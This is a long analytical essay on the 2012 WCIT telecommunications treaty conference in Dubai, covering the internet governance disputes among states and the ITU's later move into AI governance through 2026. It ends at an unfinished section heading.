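# The 2012 Dubai telecommunications conference (WCIT-12) as a precedent for AI geopolitics

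## Who governed the internet before 2012, and what did Russia and China want instead?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, held the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12) in Dubai from 3 to 14 December 2012 to revise a 1988 treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs). Member states split over whether governments should have more authority over the internet. Eighty-nine states, including Russia and China, signed the revised treaty. Fifty-five did not, including the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union. Governments now face a similar question about artificial intelligence. In July 2026 China and 28 other states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, and the ITU also works on AI.

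By the time delegates reached Dubai, governments had been arguing for a decade over who should govern the internet. Understanding that argument requires some knowledge of what the ITU does and how the internet came to run without it.

### The ITU and its 1988 treaty

Twenty European states founded the ITU in 1865 to make their telegraph lines work together. It now has 194 member states. The ITU's constitution gives each state one vote at every world conference, whatever its size. About 900 companies, universities and other bodies also belong and can take a full part in the technical work, but *Resolution 145* confirms that only states may vote. Every four years the member states meet in a Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest authority, and elect a Council to act for them between conferences.

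The ITU constitution makes the ITRs binding on all members, but a revision generally binds a state only once it consents, as David Fidler notes in *Internet Governance and International Law* (2013). No one can enforce the ITRs, either. Just before the conference, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who thought the alarm about Dubai overblown, wrote in Lawfare's *WCIT-12* that "the ITU has no army" and cannot force a state to do anything.

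Delegates adopted the ITRs in Melbourne in December 1988, when most countries still had a telephone monopoly. The published text, the ITU's *International Telecommunication Regulations* (1989), has ten short articles, most of which set out general principles. Telephone administrations, or the private operators that states recognised in their place, were to cooperate in running the international network and agree on its routes and services.

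The treaty also covered how international calls were paid for. A caller paid a "collection charge" to the operator at home. To give the operator at the other end a share, the two companies agreed on an "accounting rate" and periodically settled the balance. Suppose the rate was a dollar a minute, split evenly, and Americans called Senegal for ten million minutes while Senegalese called the United States for two million. The American operator then owed the Senegalese one a net four million dollars. Incoming calls were therefore in effect an export for a poor country with many emigrants.

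The preamble to the 1988 treaty recognised "the sovereign right of each country to regulate its telecommunications", so the idea of sovereignty over networks was already well established when China applied it to the internet. The treaty also defined telecommunication to include the transmission of "intelligence of any nature", which could cover the internet, but according to Goldsmith, most observers read the treaty as excluding internet services.

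### A network outside the treaty

The internet spread without direction from the ITU or any other intergovernmental body. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a community of engineers, operators and researchers open to anyone, develops the technical standards that machines use to exchange data. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates numerical addresses and domain names, including top-level domains such as .com and .fr.

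In 1998 the US government delegated its functions in the domain name system to ICANN, a new non-profit corporation under Californian law, and continued to supervise it through a memorandum of understanding. The government's most important power was over the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains, which could not be changed without the approval of the US Department of Commerce. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar who spoke for civil society groups in the later negotiations, writes in CircleID's *IGF, WSIS 10+ & WIC* (2015) that in 1998 Washington described its oversight as limited and temporary. But in 2005 the department announced that it would keep its authority over the root, which it gave up only in 2016.

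ICANN and the IETF use multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments all help make the rules. The alternative is intergovernmental (or multilateral) governance, in which only states decide.

The two systems would handle a request for a new top-level domain differently. Under ICANN, an applicant, usually a company, asks for the name. Engineers, rival businesses, trademark owners and campaigners can comment, and governments can give advice through a Governmental Advisory Committee. ICANN's board then decides, and until 2016 the Commerce Department approved the change to the root. Under an intergovernmental system, a state would sponsor the request and delegations would negotiate over it, possibly with the applicant in the room. If the delegations could not agree, they would vote, with each state having one vote.

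This choice was still open in 1997, when the ITU joined five other bodies in a memorandum on new top-level domains. The US government rejected the memorandum, the ITU's own Plenipotentiary Conference declined to ratify it in 1998, and ICANN got the job of managing domain names that November. According to Kleinwächter's chapter in *The Working Group on Internet Governance*, many ITU staff never accepted the loss, including Yoshio Utsumi, who was secretary-general during the negotiations that followed.

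### The challenge, from Geneva to the UN code

The first big confrontation came at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The General Assembly's 2001 resolution calling for the summit did not mention the internet. But before the Geneva meeting, Fidler reports, China proposed an international internet organization and an internet treaty, and developing countries supported the proposal. In negotiations, it became a choice between ICANN, which the United States backed, and the ITU, which China backed. NCUC's *FYI*, an observer's notes from September 2003, records a draft option for an "international, intergovernmental organization", which the observer took to mean the ITU.

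Markus Kummer, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the last round of talks, recalls in *The Working Group on Internet Governance* that the draft contained five mutually exclusive proposals. At some governments' request, he had to send out everyone without a government badge, including ICANN's president, Paul Twomey. Twomey told a reporter that diplomats, most of whom knew little about the technology, were deciding behind closed doors how 750 million people would reach the internet. The diplomats could not agree, and asked the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, to appoint a working group.

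About half of the group's 40 members came from outside government. The group defined internet governance as governments, business and civil society sharing in making principles, rules and decisions "in their respective roles", and the final text at Tunis adopted that definition word for word. The dispute over oversight lasted longer. In September 2005 the European Union surprised the other delegations by proposing to move much of the internet's management to an intergovernmental body, according to an account of the talks in Scoop. The US government reacted angrily.

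That November's compromise left ICANN and the American role unchanged. The Tunis Agenda, the summit's final text, acknowledged that the existing arrangements had "worked effectively". It also affirmed that no country should interfere in decisions about another's national domain, and it created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting open to anyone but with no decision-making power. According to an article in Third World Resurgence, which takes the side of developing countries, the United States and its allies resisted even that much.

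Kleinwächter seems too generous in treating Tunis as the moment when all the governments accepted the multistakeholder model, because each side could quote the half of the summit's formula it liked. As WSIS's *Chapter Three* (2005) restated it, the internet's management should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with a promise to involve everyone besides governments. In May 2009 the Chinese delegation asked to end the Internet Governance Forum, saying it was useless, as CircleID's *China Calls for End to Internet Governance Forum* (2009) reported.

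Meanwhile, the ITU opened another route in 2006, when it decided to review the ITRs and hold a conference in 2012 to amend them. The reason was ordinary, since the treaty was about telephone calls and was plainly out of date. But unlike the IGF, the conference would let any member state freely propose any amendment, give votes only to states, and produce a text that would become international law for those that accepted it.

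China had a worked-out doctrine of internet sovereignty. By 2012 it was calling cyber sovereignty "the natural extension of state sovereignty into cyberspace", as quoted in *The Dinosaurs Last Hurrah* (2012) by the Berlin think tank GPPi. China already had this aim at WSIS, where, Kleinwächter recalls, the head of its delegation made clear that protecting its national cyberspace came first. A Chinese amendment of May 2003, *Amendment to Paragraph 7 and Paragraph 10*, would have subjected the freedom to share information to limits for national security, public order, health and morals, taken from the UN covenant on civil and political rights.

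China was already applying the doctrine at home. In *China's "Internet Sovereignty" in the Wake of WCIT-12* (2013), Min Jiang writes that the state kept the backbone network in the hands of a few national champions such as China Telecom, filtered foreign traffic through the Great Firewall, and left private platforms to censor themselves. She interprets this as putting the state's authority ahead of the people who use the network.

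Russia emphasized security. In 2003 it wanted the Geneva declaration to cover "information security" in military as well as civil matters. The WSIS *Draft Declaration of Principles* (2003) included similar language, not yet agreed, and a paragraph under which states would negotiate among themselves any internet question that involved national sovereignty.

China and Russia put forward a common position in September 2011, when they and some other countries sent the UN an International Code of Conduct for Information Security. Under the code, states would curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability". An article or a video could therefore count as a threat, whereas Western officials usually use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting machines and data from attack. Fidler finds the same idea in a 2008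 agreement of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group to which both countries belong. Their full sovereigntist position is that each state controls the internet on its own territory and that states together write the international rules.

### Three separate grievances

Critics of the existing system tended to treat three complaints as one: the United States held a privileged position, they had lost telephone revenue, and states had too little control over content and security. Different governments cared about different complaints, and addressing one would not necessarily address the others.

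Resentment of the American role was the most widely shared grievance. In November 2003 The Washington Times (2003) named China, Brazil, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia as leaders of the push for UN or government control, and Utsumi told the paper that South Africa, Senegal and many other African countries were keen on a UN role. The European Union briefly took much the same view in 2005. The complaint is hard to answer because the US government had the final say over a list that every other country's websites and email relied on, including those on its own national domain. No treaty had given the US that authority, and it had gone back on a promise to reduce its role.

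The usual defence was that the system worked ("if it ain't broke, don't fix it", as Kummer sums it up), and the critics had conceded at Tunis that it did. But good conduct in the past does not show that the right party held the power. Still, the complaint did not establish that the ITU should take over, because the United States could give up its role while the rest of ICANN stayed in place, which is roughly what happened in 2016.

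The lost revenue mattered most to states, many of them in Africa and the Middle East, whose operators had depended on income from incoming international calls. Some European telephone companies made a similar complaint. Email and internet calls had replaced expensive telephone minutes. A local operator now paid for the bandwidth to bring in foreign traffic and, unlike with telephone calls, collected nothing from the companies that sent it. The strongest form of the argument was about investment. Settlements for telephone calls had brought hard currency to countries that needed to build networks, while American content firms profited from those networks without making a comparable payment.

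But cheap communication greatly benefited those countries' own citizens. Goldsmith also doubted that a treaty could bring the money back. A state may already charge what it likes for carrying traffic within its borders, but it lacks the bargaining power to make a foreign company pay, and the ITRs could not provide that power. He allowed that treaty language might help slightly, for instance by giving a regulator in Mongolia some legal backing to charge Google or Facebook.

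China and Russia were the main governments seeking control over content and security, with support from others that watch their citizens' speech closely. There is a serious case for such control, because fraud, spam and network attacks cross borders, and a government can do little about a server abroad without help from the state where it is located. Human rights law also permits some limits on speech, and the ITU's constitution already lets states stop private messages that appear dangerous to their security or contrary to public order.

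If states could already censor at home, they did not need a new treaty to do it. But they stood to gain legitimacy from one, and perhaps a claim on other states' cooperation. Fidler worried that governments that see ideas as security threats would use a vague treaty duty on security as legal cover for repression.

Defenders of the multistakeholder system could also argue that governments lacked the technical knowledge to run the internet alone. In July 2003, at the first session of the summit's internet working group, the government official chairing the meeting introduced the internet as a new kind of mass medium, to be regulated like the press or broadcasting. The head of the Asia-Pacific address registry had to explain why it was something else. The Civil Society Internet Governance Caucus (2003) told the same meeting that no single body could manage the internet's technical coordination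 alone. Dispersed authority also left censors without a central point of control.

The system was not as equally open to everyone as its defenders thought. Anyone may join an IETF discussion, but it is easier for people whose employers pay for their time. South Africa complained to Kummer that it did not recognise itself in "developing country" representatives who worked for multinational corporations.

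Governments had usually argued over these issues in separate forums. The revision of the ITRs brought all these disputes to one conference, where states with quite different complaints could support the same text. Brazil and India had shared a complaint about the United States since 2003, but Brazil signed the text in Dubai and India did not.

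## Why did the United States and its allies refuse to sign in Dubai?

Before the conference, the ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, promised that the internet was not on the agenda and that decisions would be made by consensus. CircleID's *UN Moves on Internet Governance* (2012) reports that in April 2012 he told governments in person that the treaty talks would not take up internet governance, and that a European delegation asked for his words to go into the preparatory document. That summer, HumanIPO quoted him as saying "We will not vote on any issues" because "voting means winners and losers".

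He didn't really have the authority to make either promise. The conference had to consider whatever its member states proposed, and Fidler notes that the ITU's rules favor consensus but allow votes. By June the preparatory papers totaled about 375 pages, and CircleID's *WCIT Prep Denoument* (2012) found terms such as Internet Protocol, spam, cybersecurity, naming and addressing in the proposals.

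### What Russia and the phone companies proposed

Russia proposed a new article on the internet, Article 3A, in the ITU's compilation of proposals (2012). Its first clause used the Tunis summit's definition of internet governance as shared work. The next gave member states "equal rights to manage the Internet", including the power to assign names and addresses and take them back. ICANN already did that job, and the clause would have given governments a treaty claim to it. Another clause recognised each state's sovereign right to make policy on internet governance and to regulate its "national Internet segment".

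The European Telecommunications Network Operators' Association, which represents large phone companies, wanted to change who pays for internet traffic. A company such as Google and the people who watch its videos each pay for their own connection. Under the association's principle of "sending party pays", Google would also have paid the viewer's operator for delivering the video. A Senegalese operator would then have earned money when someone in Dakar watched YouTube, much as it once did from incoming phone calls. On the day the conference opened, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller (2012) warned in *Internet revolution in crisis* that changing the business model could stifle innovation and leave the internet walled off by country. Negotiators dropped the idea from the text, as Terry Kramer (2012), head of the American delegation, told reporters in *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks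 on the WCIT*.

The Russian proposal lasted longer. During the first week the conference chairman, Mohamed Al-Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, left the internet to informal talks, which produced nothing. On the Friday the UAE announced a joint text with Saudi Arabia, China and several others. Kleinwächter writes in CircleID's *WCIT and Internet Governance* (2012) that this text, Document 47, contained nearly all the controversial parts of Russia's article. Touré then brokered a compromise in which the treaty would leave out the internet and a non-binding resolution would deal with it.

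### Two late nights

The chairman presented his overall compromise on Wednesday 12 December. In a 2012 speech, *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Strickling*, Lawrence Strickling, the US Commerce Department's official for communications, complained that only about twenty countries had seen it the day before. When other delegations objected, he said, countries kept scolding them for upsetting a "careful compromise" they had played no part in.

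Delegates reached the internet resolution, Resolution 3, long after midnight, when some delegations were asleep. Saudi Arabia opposed an amendment recognising that the existing arrangements had worked well, and Russia threatened to bring back Document 47 if anyone changed the text. At nearly two in the morning the chairman, Al-Ghanim, asked for a show of name plates to "measure the room's temperature". By Kleinwächter's account, about 50 to 60 delegations supported the resolution and 30 to 40 preferred to delete it. Al-Ghanim declared that the resolution would stay. Monika Ermert (2012) reported in *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution* that New Zealand, Sweden and Spain entered reservations. Later that morning Al-Ghanim explained that he had not held a formal vote, but he did not reopen the text.

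On Thursday evening he offered the treaty as a package and said delegates had agreed on more than 95 percent of it. According to the transcript, the ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 14* (2012), regional groups then asked for three changes. Iran, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, wanted a sentence saying the treaty did not deal with content, and nobody objected. Tanzania, speaking for the African group, wanted to add "naming, addressing and identification" to a clause on telephone numbers. Canada refused, and Tanzania withdrew the request. Nigeria, also for the African group, asked the conference to recognise member states' right of access to international telecommunication networks and services.

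The last request caused a long argument. The United States, Sweden and Britain said that human rights belonged to individuals, not states. Botswana's delegate answered that a state could not provide services to its citizens unless it had access itself, and China's delegate said that some rights, such as development, belonged to countries as well as people. Touré advised the chairman, Al-Ghanim, to stick to his original text, and Al-Ghanim repeatedly tried to move on without the African clause. Iran then moved to close the debate and vote. The motion passed by 93 votes to none, with 16 abstentions, and the clause by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. Al-Ghanim declared the package adopted. Kramer immediately said that the United States could not sign.

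The other governments then made speeches, and several were undecided, so the headline of eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* is misleading. Britain, Denmark and the Czech Republic said they could not sign, and Canada rejected the main contested provisions. Sweden, Poland, New Zealand, Kenya and Costa Rica wanted to consult at home. The Dutch would not sign the next day but would take the text to their ministers and parliament. Egypt signed, although Kramer told reporters that it had also voiced concerns.

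The conference drew 151 states, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012). Of the 144 with voting rights, 89 signed on Friday 14 December and 55 did not. The signatories included Russia, China, Iran, the Arab states, most of the African states present, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Turkey and South Korea. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the EU members did not sign, and neither did India, Kenya, Costa Rica or Colombia. India's delegate had congratulated the chairman on a successful conference the evening before. Touré said the signatories represented most of the world's people. Mueller estimated in the Internet Governance Project's *ITU Phobia* (2012) that the non-signatories accounted for about two-thirds of the telecommunications and internet economy.

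The vote on access may have led some countries not to sign. Pepper and Sharp, policy specialists at the network equipment company Cisco, believe it split the conference more than any other dispute did, because delegations had no time to consult their capitals about the new clause. (Sharp was also a private-sector adviser to the American delegation.) Chile and Peru fit this explanation, since Argentina had named both as supporters of the package at the start of the evening, before the clause was added, and neither signed. But the United States would probably have refused anyway, since Kramer said the decision had not caused his delegation much anguish and listed objections that predated the vote.

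### The contested clauses

The preamble gained two sentences. The first commits states to applying the treaty "in a manner that respects and upholds their human rights obligations". The United States accepted this and wanted to add that the treaty did not change those obligations, but the chairman, Al-Ghanim, left the addition out because an earlier session had not accepted it. The second, an African proposal, reads: "These Regulations recognize the right of access of Member States to international telecommunication services." Opponents thought it created a new human right for governments. Al-Ghanim tried to satisfy them by putting it in a separate paragraph from the human rights commitment, but Canada still objected.

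Fidler finds the meaning of this right of access unclear. Pepper and Sharp trace it to a proposal from Sudan and Cuba aimed at American and European sanctions. If an American company had cut off the Cuban government to comply with US law, Cuba could perhaps have called that a breach of the treaty. The claim would have been weak, since the sentence is in the preamble and does not oblige anyone to supply a service. When a Reuters reporter asked whether the United States wanted to keep the ability to disconnect other countries, Kramer replied that any one of five to seven huge issues would have ruled out signing, and access was not among those he went on to describe.

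Under Article 1, the treaty now applies to "operating agencies, authorized or recognized by a Member State" that provide international telecommunications to the public. The United States had wanted to keep the established term "recognized operating agencies" because it feared that the new wording would bring in internet providers, cloud companies and private or government networks. Supporters answered that the change did not widen the treaty's scope. Pepper and Sharp would accept that reading but continue to monitor the issue. The words "to the public" do seem to exclude internal networks such as a bank's or an army's. But many internet providers sell to the public under a state licence, so the American objection was better founded than most.

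The same article contains the sentence that Iran read out: "These Regulations do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications." Fidler sees a tension between this sentence and the promise on human rights, because freedom of expression is partly about content. The sentence ought to have reassured the refusing states, but fears about the two articles on security and spam remained. Delegates knew these articles as 5A and 5B, and they became Articles 6 and 7 in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013).

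Under Article 5A, states "shall individually and collectively endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of international networks and avoid technical harm to them. Kramer objected that the treaty was the wrong place to address security and warned that a government could claim it had to inspect messages to protect the network. His worry had some basis, since China and Russia counted certain ideas as threats to information security. But the article is about technical harm, and the negotiators had dropped the terms "information security" and "cybersecurity" used in earlier proposals.

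Someone who had been in Dubai with the British delegation argued in a comment on Mueller's blog that Articles 5A and 5B brought an ITU technical standard, Y.2770, much closer to being compulsory. The standard covers deep packet inspection, in which an operator examines the contents of data as well as the address. Mueller called the argument irrational because the treaty never mentions the standard. Under Article 1, even a reference to an ITU standard would not give it the legal status of the treaty.

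### What Article 5B would have allowed

Under Article 5B, states should "endeavour to take necessary measures" against the spread of "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" and are encouraged to cooperate. Some African governments had pressed for the article, saying that spam was using up a large share of their international bandwidth. Kramer objected that spam is a form of content, so a government with authority to regulate it could go on to regulate political speech. The article's defenders could reply that it is only a recommendation ("should", where Article 5A has "shall") and that it does not mention content. But it is loosely drafted. Pepper and Sharp point out that it makes no exception for mass emergency alerts such as tsunami warnings.

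Article 5B would have given governments no new power to order their internet providers to block, for example, every email that mentions an opposition rally. Kramer himself acknowledged that countries have sovereignty at home and "can do what they want".

If the emails came from a server in Sweden, the government could cite the article and ask the Swedish authorities to stop them. But it could make the same request without a treaty, and Sweden could refuse in either case. The ITRs have no procedure for settling disputes, as Lawfare pointed out, and Sweden did not sign the new version.

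But the government would have gained an excuse. If other countries accused it of censorship, it could reply that a treaty called for it to stop unsolicited bulk email and that the opposition's newsletter fit that description. The excuse would be weak, because a filter that searches for the name of a rally selects messages by their content and would catch even a private note between two friends. A government that blocked all mass mailings from the opposition's server, whatever their content, would have a better excuse. Kramer had this kind of danger in mind when he said he did not want governments to be able to point to a treaty as the source of their right to act.

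### Harmless resolution or Trojan horse?

Resolution 3 was the only contested text that openly dealt with the internet. It declares that "all governments should have an equal role and responsibility for international internet governance", invites states to develop their positions on the internet within the ITU, and instructs the secretary-general to help the ITU play an active part. Kramer thought this extended the ITU's role directly into the internet, contrary to what Touré had promised. He thought moving the subject from the treaty to a resolution made little difference, because people would still conclude that the conference had entered internet governance.

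Kleinwächter asked whether the resolution was harmless or a Trojan horse, fearing that governments could use it to build a rival "multistakeholder" system inside the ITU, under their own leadership. The resolution endorses the multistakeholder model, but only "as expressed in" paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda, which makes policy authority over the internet "the sovereign right of States". It leaves out paragraph 34, which contains the shared definition of internet governance, and paragraph 55, which recognises that existing arrangements have worked. It also does not mention cooperation with ICANN or the IETF. Kleinwächter thought a few added lines would have fixed these problems.

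The omissions were probably deliberate, given how Saudi Arabia and Russia reacted to the attempt to fix one. But whatever its sponsors wanted, the resolution was not binding. Fidler concludes that it contained nothing new, legally or politically, since the ITU had discussed internet governance for years and would have continued anyway. It also instructed the secretary-general to support the participation of "all other stakeholders", which is hard to reconcile with a simple takeover by governments.

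### Was the refusal justified?

Mueller thought the Americans had won and then treated their victory as a defeat. The word "internet" does not appear in the treaty. The final text dropped "sending party pays" and any claim over names and addresses, and its security article was much weaker than what some states had proposed. He blamed "ITU phobia", by which he meant an exaggerated fear of a weak and declining organization that has no control over how the internet works. He thought the real danger came from states, which have many other ways to extend their power, and that people who focused on the ITU tended to overlook what Western governments were doing, such as retaining data on their citizens' communications. He also found the American position inconsistent. If revising the treaty was so dangerous, the United States should have opposed it from the start, but in March 2008 it had called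 the revision important and necessary.

Mueller did not want governments to run the internet, and he wrote that a system of one vote per state would be a disaster for free communication. But he argued that nothing in the text came close to creating one, and people on the other side of the argument partly agreed. Pepper and Sharp list much the same victories. Access Now's *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), from a digital rights advocacy group, also found that the most threatening proposals had failed, though it warned that some remaining provisions could lend legitimacy to greater government authority.

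He was less convincing about the procedure. He wrote that Touré had kept his promise of consensus on the treaty and that the only problem was Resolution 3. But the access clause is part of the treaty, and delegates added it by a vote of 77 to 33.

Kramer conceded that the text posed few risks in the near or medium term. He also said, incorrectly, that the ITRs were not legally binding; they bind the states that accept them. But he worried about the standard the treaty would set, a concern close to Fidler's about legal cover for repression.

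Russia showed when it signed that a government might read a lot into the treaty. It declared that it regarded the internet as a new global telecommunication infrastructure and reserved the right to make policy, "including international policy", on internet governance. The policy claim closely follows the article that Russia had failed to get into the treaty. The declaration did not bind any other country.

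The United States could have signed with its own reservation, a formal statement rejecting the clauses it disliked. That would have dealt with any legal risk about as well as refusing to sign, but other governments could still have presented the treaty as a global agreement, which was Kramer's main concern. The refusal therefore makes more sense as a way to withhold approval than as protection against Articles 5A and 5B, which could have done little harm.

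Withholding approval had a drawback, however, because developing countries had come to Dubai with practical complaints. Other delegations had referred them to forums in which, they said, they had no place. Speaking for the African group after the vote, South Africa said that developing countries had taken no part in making the 1988 treaty and that on the internet they were "just recipients and consumers". On the day of the signing, Strickling acknowledged that many of the countries between the two camps had legitimate worries about spam, child pornography and paying for networks. They were not committed to solving these problems through the ITU, he said, but it was the global institution they knew best.

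## What did the refusal change, and how did the ITU move into AI?

The Dubai conference left the ITU with two versions of the same treaty. The 2012 ITRs took effect on 1 January 2015, but only between states that had accepted them. As Fidler notes, every other state stayed under the 1988 text.

A state that signed the revised treaty could become a party without doing anything more. According to ITU's *List of Countries Parties to the Revised ITRs (Dubai, 2012)* (2018), the treaty applied provisionally to every signatory that did not object when it signed. If a signatory had not told the ITU of its decision by the end of 2017, its silence counted as consent. In April 2018 the treaty had 91 parties, two more than had signed in Dubai but fewer than half of the ITU's members.

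### Two treaties, one telephone network

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if two states have only one version of a treaty in common, that version governs between them. The 1988 text therefore applies between a state bound by the 2012 text and a state still bound by the 1988 one. Russia cannot hold the United States to the 2012 articles on security and spam, but both countries still have their 1988 obligations to each other.

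The companies that carry a call from Moscow to New York would hardly notice which version of the treaty applied, because both let states allow "special arrangements" (Article 13 in the ITU's 2012 text). These let companies agree on prices and routes by contract and ignore the treaty's payment rules.

ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) contains the best evidence on whether the split did any harm. European governments surveyed operators in their region and found none that used the ITRs or had run into trouble because there were two versions. A survey of post-Soviet states found that operators there cite the ITRs in their contracts, and that some agreements between governments also refer to them. Each group's findings suited its position, since the Europeans oppose revising the treaty and most of the post-Soviet states want a new one.

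Even the members who wanted a single treaty complained only in general terms that having two versions made the ITRs less effective and hurt the ITU's image. The report gives no example of a failed call or a lost contract. In 2013 Fidler worried that the legal fragmentation could disrupt business planning, but that seems not to have happened so far.

### What came after Dubai, and what came from it

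In June 2013, six months after the conference, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency was collecting internet communications on a vast scale. Kramer had warned in Dubai about governments inspecting messages, and his warning now applied to his own government. The disclosures were unrelated to the conference, but they revived the old resentment of the American role.

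They also made the division between the two camps less clear. Brazil, which had signed the treaty, hosted the NETmundial meeting in São Paulo in April 2014, where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners drafted principles for the internet together. A month earlier, the US Commerce Department had announced that it would give up its oversight of domain names, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. The department's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016.

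That condition was essentially the American position in Dubai. The 89 signatures there may have helped persuade Washington that its special role had become a liability, but the United States had already called the role temporary in 1998, and the timing suggests that Snowden's leaks mattered more.

Dubai had a clearer influence on the ITU's next Plenipotentiary Conference, held in Busan, South Korea, in late 2014. The conference did not adopt India's proposal that the ITU work on keeping each country's domestic internet traffic within its borders. It left the ITU's role in the internet roughly unchanged and sent the ITRs for another review. The states that had won the votes in Dubai could perhaps have won again, but by then they knew that a majority could not bind the countries whose companies ran much of the internet.

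Eleven years later, it was the United States that threatened to force a vote, during the UN's 20-year review of WSIS. The review ended in New York on 17 December 2025 with a text that made the IGF permanent. Kleinwächter reports in *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*, a bulletin from the German domain registry DENIC, that governments objected to 55 of the 127 paragraphs during the negotiations. Russia and some developing countries wanted to give the IGF a governmental track with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. They got only a promise of more dialogue between governments, with everyone else taking part.

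The American delegation objected to references to gender, climate and the UN's development goals, and indicated it would probably ask for a vote. Leading US technology companies then wrote to the State Department in support of the IGF. On the last day the United States spoke after everyone else and let the text pass, but distanced itself from many paragraphs.

The Dubai conference had little to do with this outcome. The IGF and the definition of internet governance that the new text repeats both came from the Tunis summit, and governments had worked by consensus in the WSIS process since 2003. At most, the refusal in Dubai kept a rival set of rules from gaining general acceptance in the meantime.

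### A review that no one could finish

The ITU gave the ITRs to three expert groups in turn. The first met four times in 2017 and 2018, the second six times between 2019 and 2022, and the third six times between October 2023 and January 2026. The third group could not agree on what to do next and listed four options: suspend the discussion, suspend it until there is consensus, set up another group, or hold a new WCIT that could revise or abolish the treaty.

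The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, an organization of mostly post-Soviet telecommunications authorities, argues for a new conference. In a statement annexed to the ITU report, it says that some countries write technology treaties in closed regional groups and then prevent developing countries from writing one in the ITU. It argues that a new conference would take nothing away from states that prefer the 1988 text, because they could keep it.

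The refusing states have managed well under the old text since 2015, which supports that last point but does not address Kramer's concern about the legitimacy a treaty could lend. Other members of the expert group had a more practical objection. Some states wanted revised ITRs to cover AI, satellite constellations, online trade and much else, and the objectors thought a treaty was too inflexible for technologies that change so quickly.

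Russia has also returned to internet governance. In May 2026, the ITU Council forwarded to the Plenipotentiary Conference a Russian proposal to consider new principles for "responsible Internet governance", according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in May 2026* (2026). The principles would aim to stop a state from interfering with another's internet, deliberately disrupting its connectivity or "unilaterally establishing rules and regulations for the global network". The part about connectivity resembles the right of access that the African group won in Dubai. The proposal is milder than Russia's 2012 bid for control of names and addresses. But Russia also told an ITU working group that it would again raise the issue of state oversight of the internet's critical resources, as Kleinwächter reports in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment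 July to August 2026* (2026).

All this came before the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha (PP-26), which ran from 9 to 27 November 2026. The ITU's Resolution 146 is the basis for the reviews of the ITRs. Some proposals would have used it to reopen treaty negotiations, while others would have ended the reviews. A group of African countries filed an amendment only two days before the opening, as CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported. The European Union had settled its position in June, and the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) rules out supporting a new WCIT or any substantive revision of the treaty. The Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, warned that a new conference could revive the split of 2012.

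The conference's decision on Resolution 146 is not yet public. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November but restricted them to authorized users, and that the ITU's closing announcement does not explain what happened to these proposals. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed. CircleID does not connect the missing signatures with any dispute, and they are not evidence of a repeat of the Dubai refusal.

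### How the ITU took up AI

The ITU started working on AI before its members had agreed that it should. Its AI for Good programme began with a 2017 summit in Geneva and now also covers technical standards and training. At the summits, companies and researchers show uses of AI in fields such as health care and farming, and officials and executives discuss policy. In July 2026 the summit and the WSIS Forum together drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

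AI for Good does not license models or inspect laboratories, and it cannot order a company to withdraw a product. The ITU's technical standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. The same limit applies to a group announced that week to work on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Compare the Cloud's *Geneva Digital Week closes with a new global AI governance body* (2026) reports that the group will develop frameworks for holding someone accountable for what agents do.

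Governments struggled to give this work a formal basis. At the 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference, also held in Dubai, the United States, Europe and other regions proposed a mandate on AI. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group that attended, reports that governments could not agree on how far the mandate should reach and adopted no resolution. The ITU continued the work informally. In Bucharest in 2022, its members adopted Resolution 214, whose title pairs AI with telecommunications and information technology. Tying AI to the ITU's existing field probably made the resolution easier to accept, since governments had disagreed about scope in 2018.

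On 2 July 2026 the ITU added an AI for Good Global Commission. Its chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. The other members include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, the heads of UNESCO and the World Trade Organization, and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. Kleinwächter points out that the commission plans to promote multistakeholder governance but has no one from civil society. Companies have a large place in the commission, so it is not quite the government-led version he had feared in 2012, and as an advocacy body it cannot bind anyone.

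PP-26 then made AI one of the ITU's priorities for the next four years. In the headline of its closing release of 27 November, the ITU announced that governments had achieved "consensus on AI", digital resilience and communications on the Moon (listed in *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements*, 2026). Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, also reports that the participating states reached agreement. According to CircleID, the AI priorities include standards for security and interoperability (making different systems work together). The conference also agreed to build technical expertise in developing countries.

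### Why was there consensus on AI?

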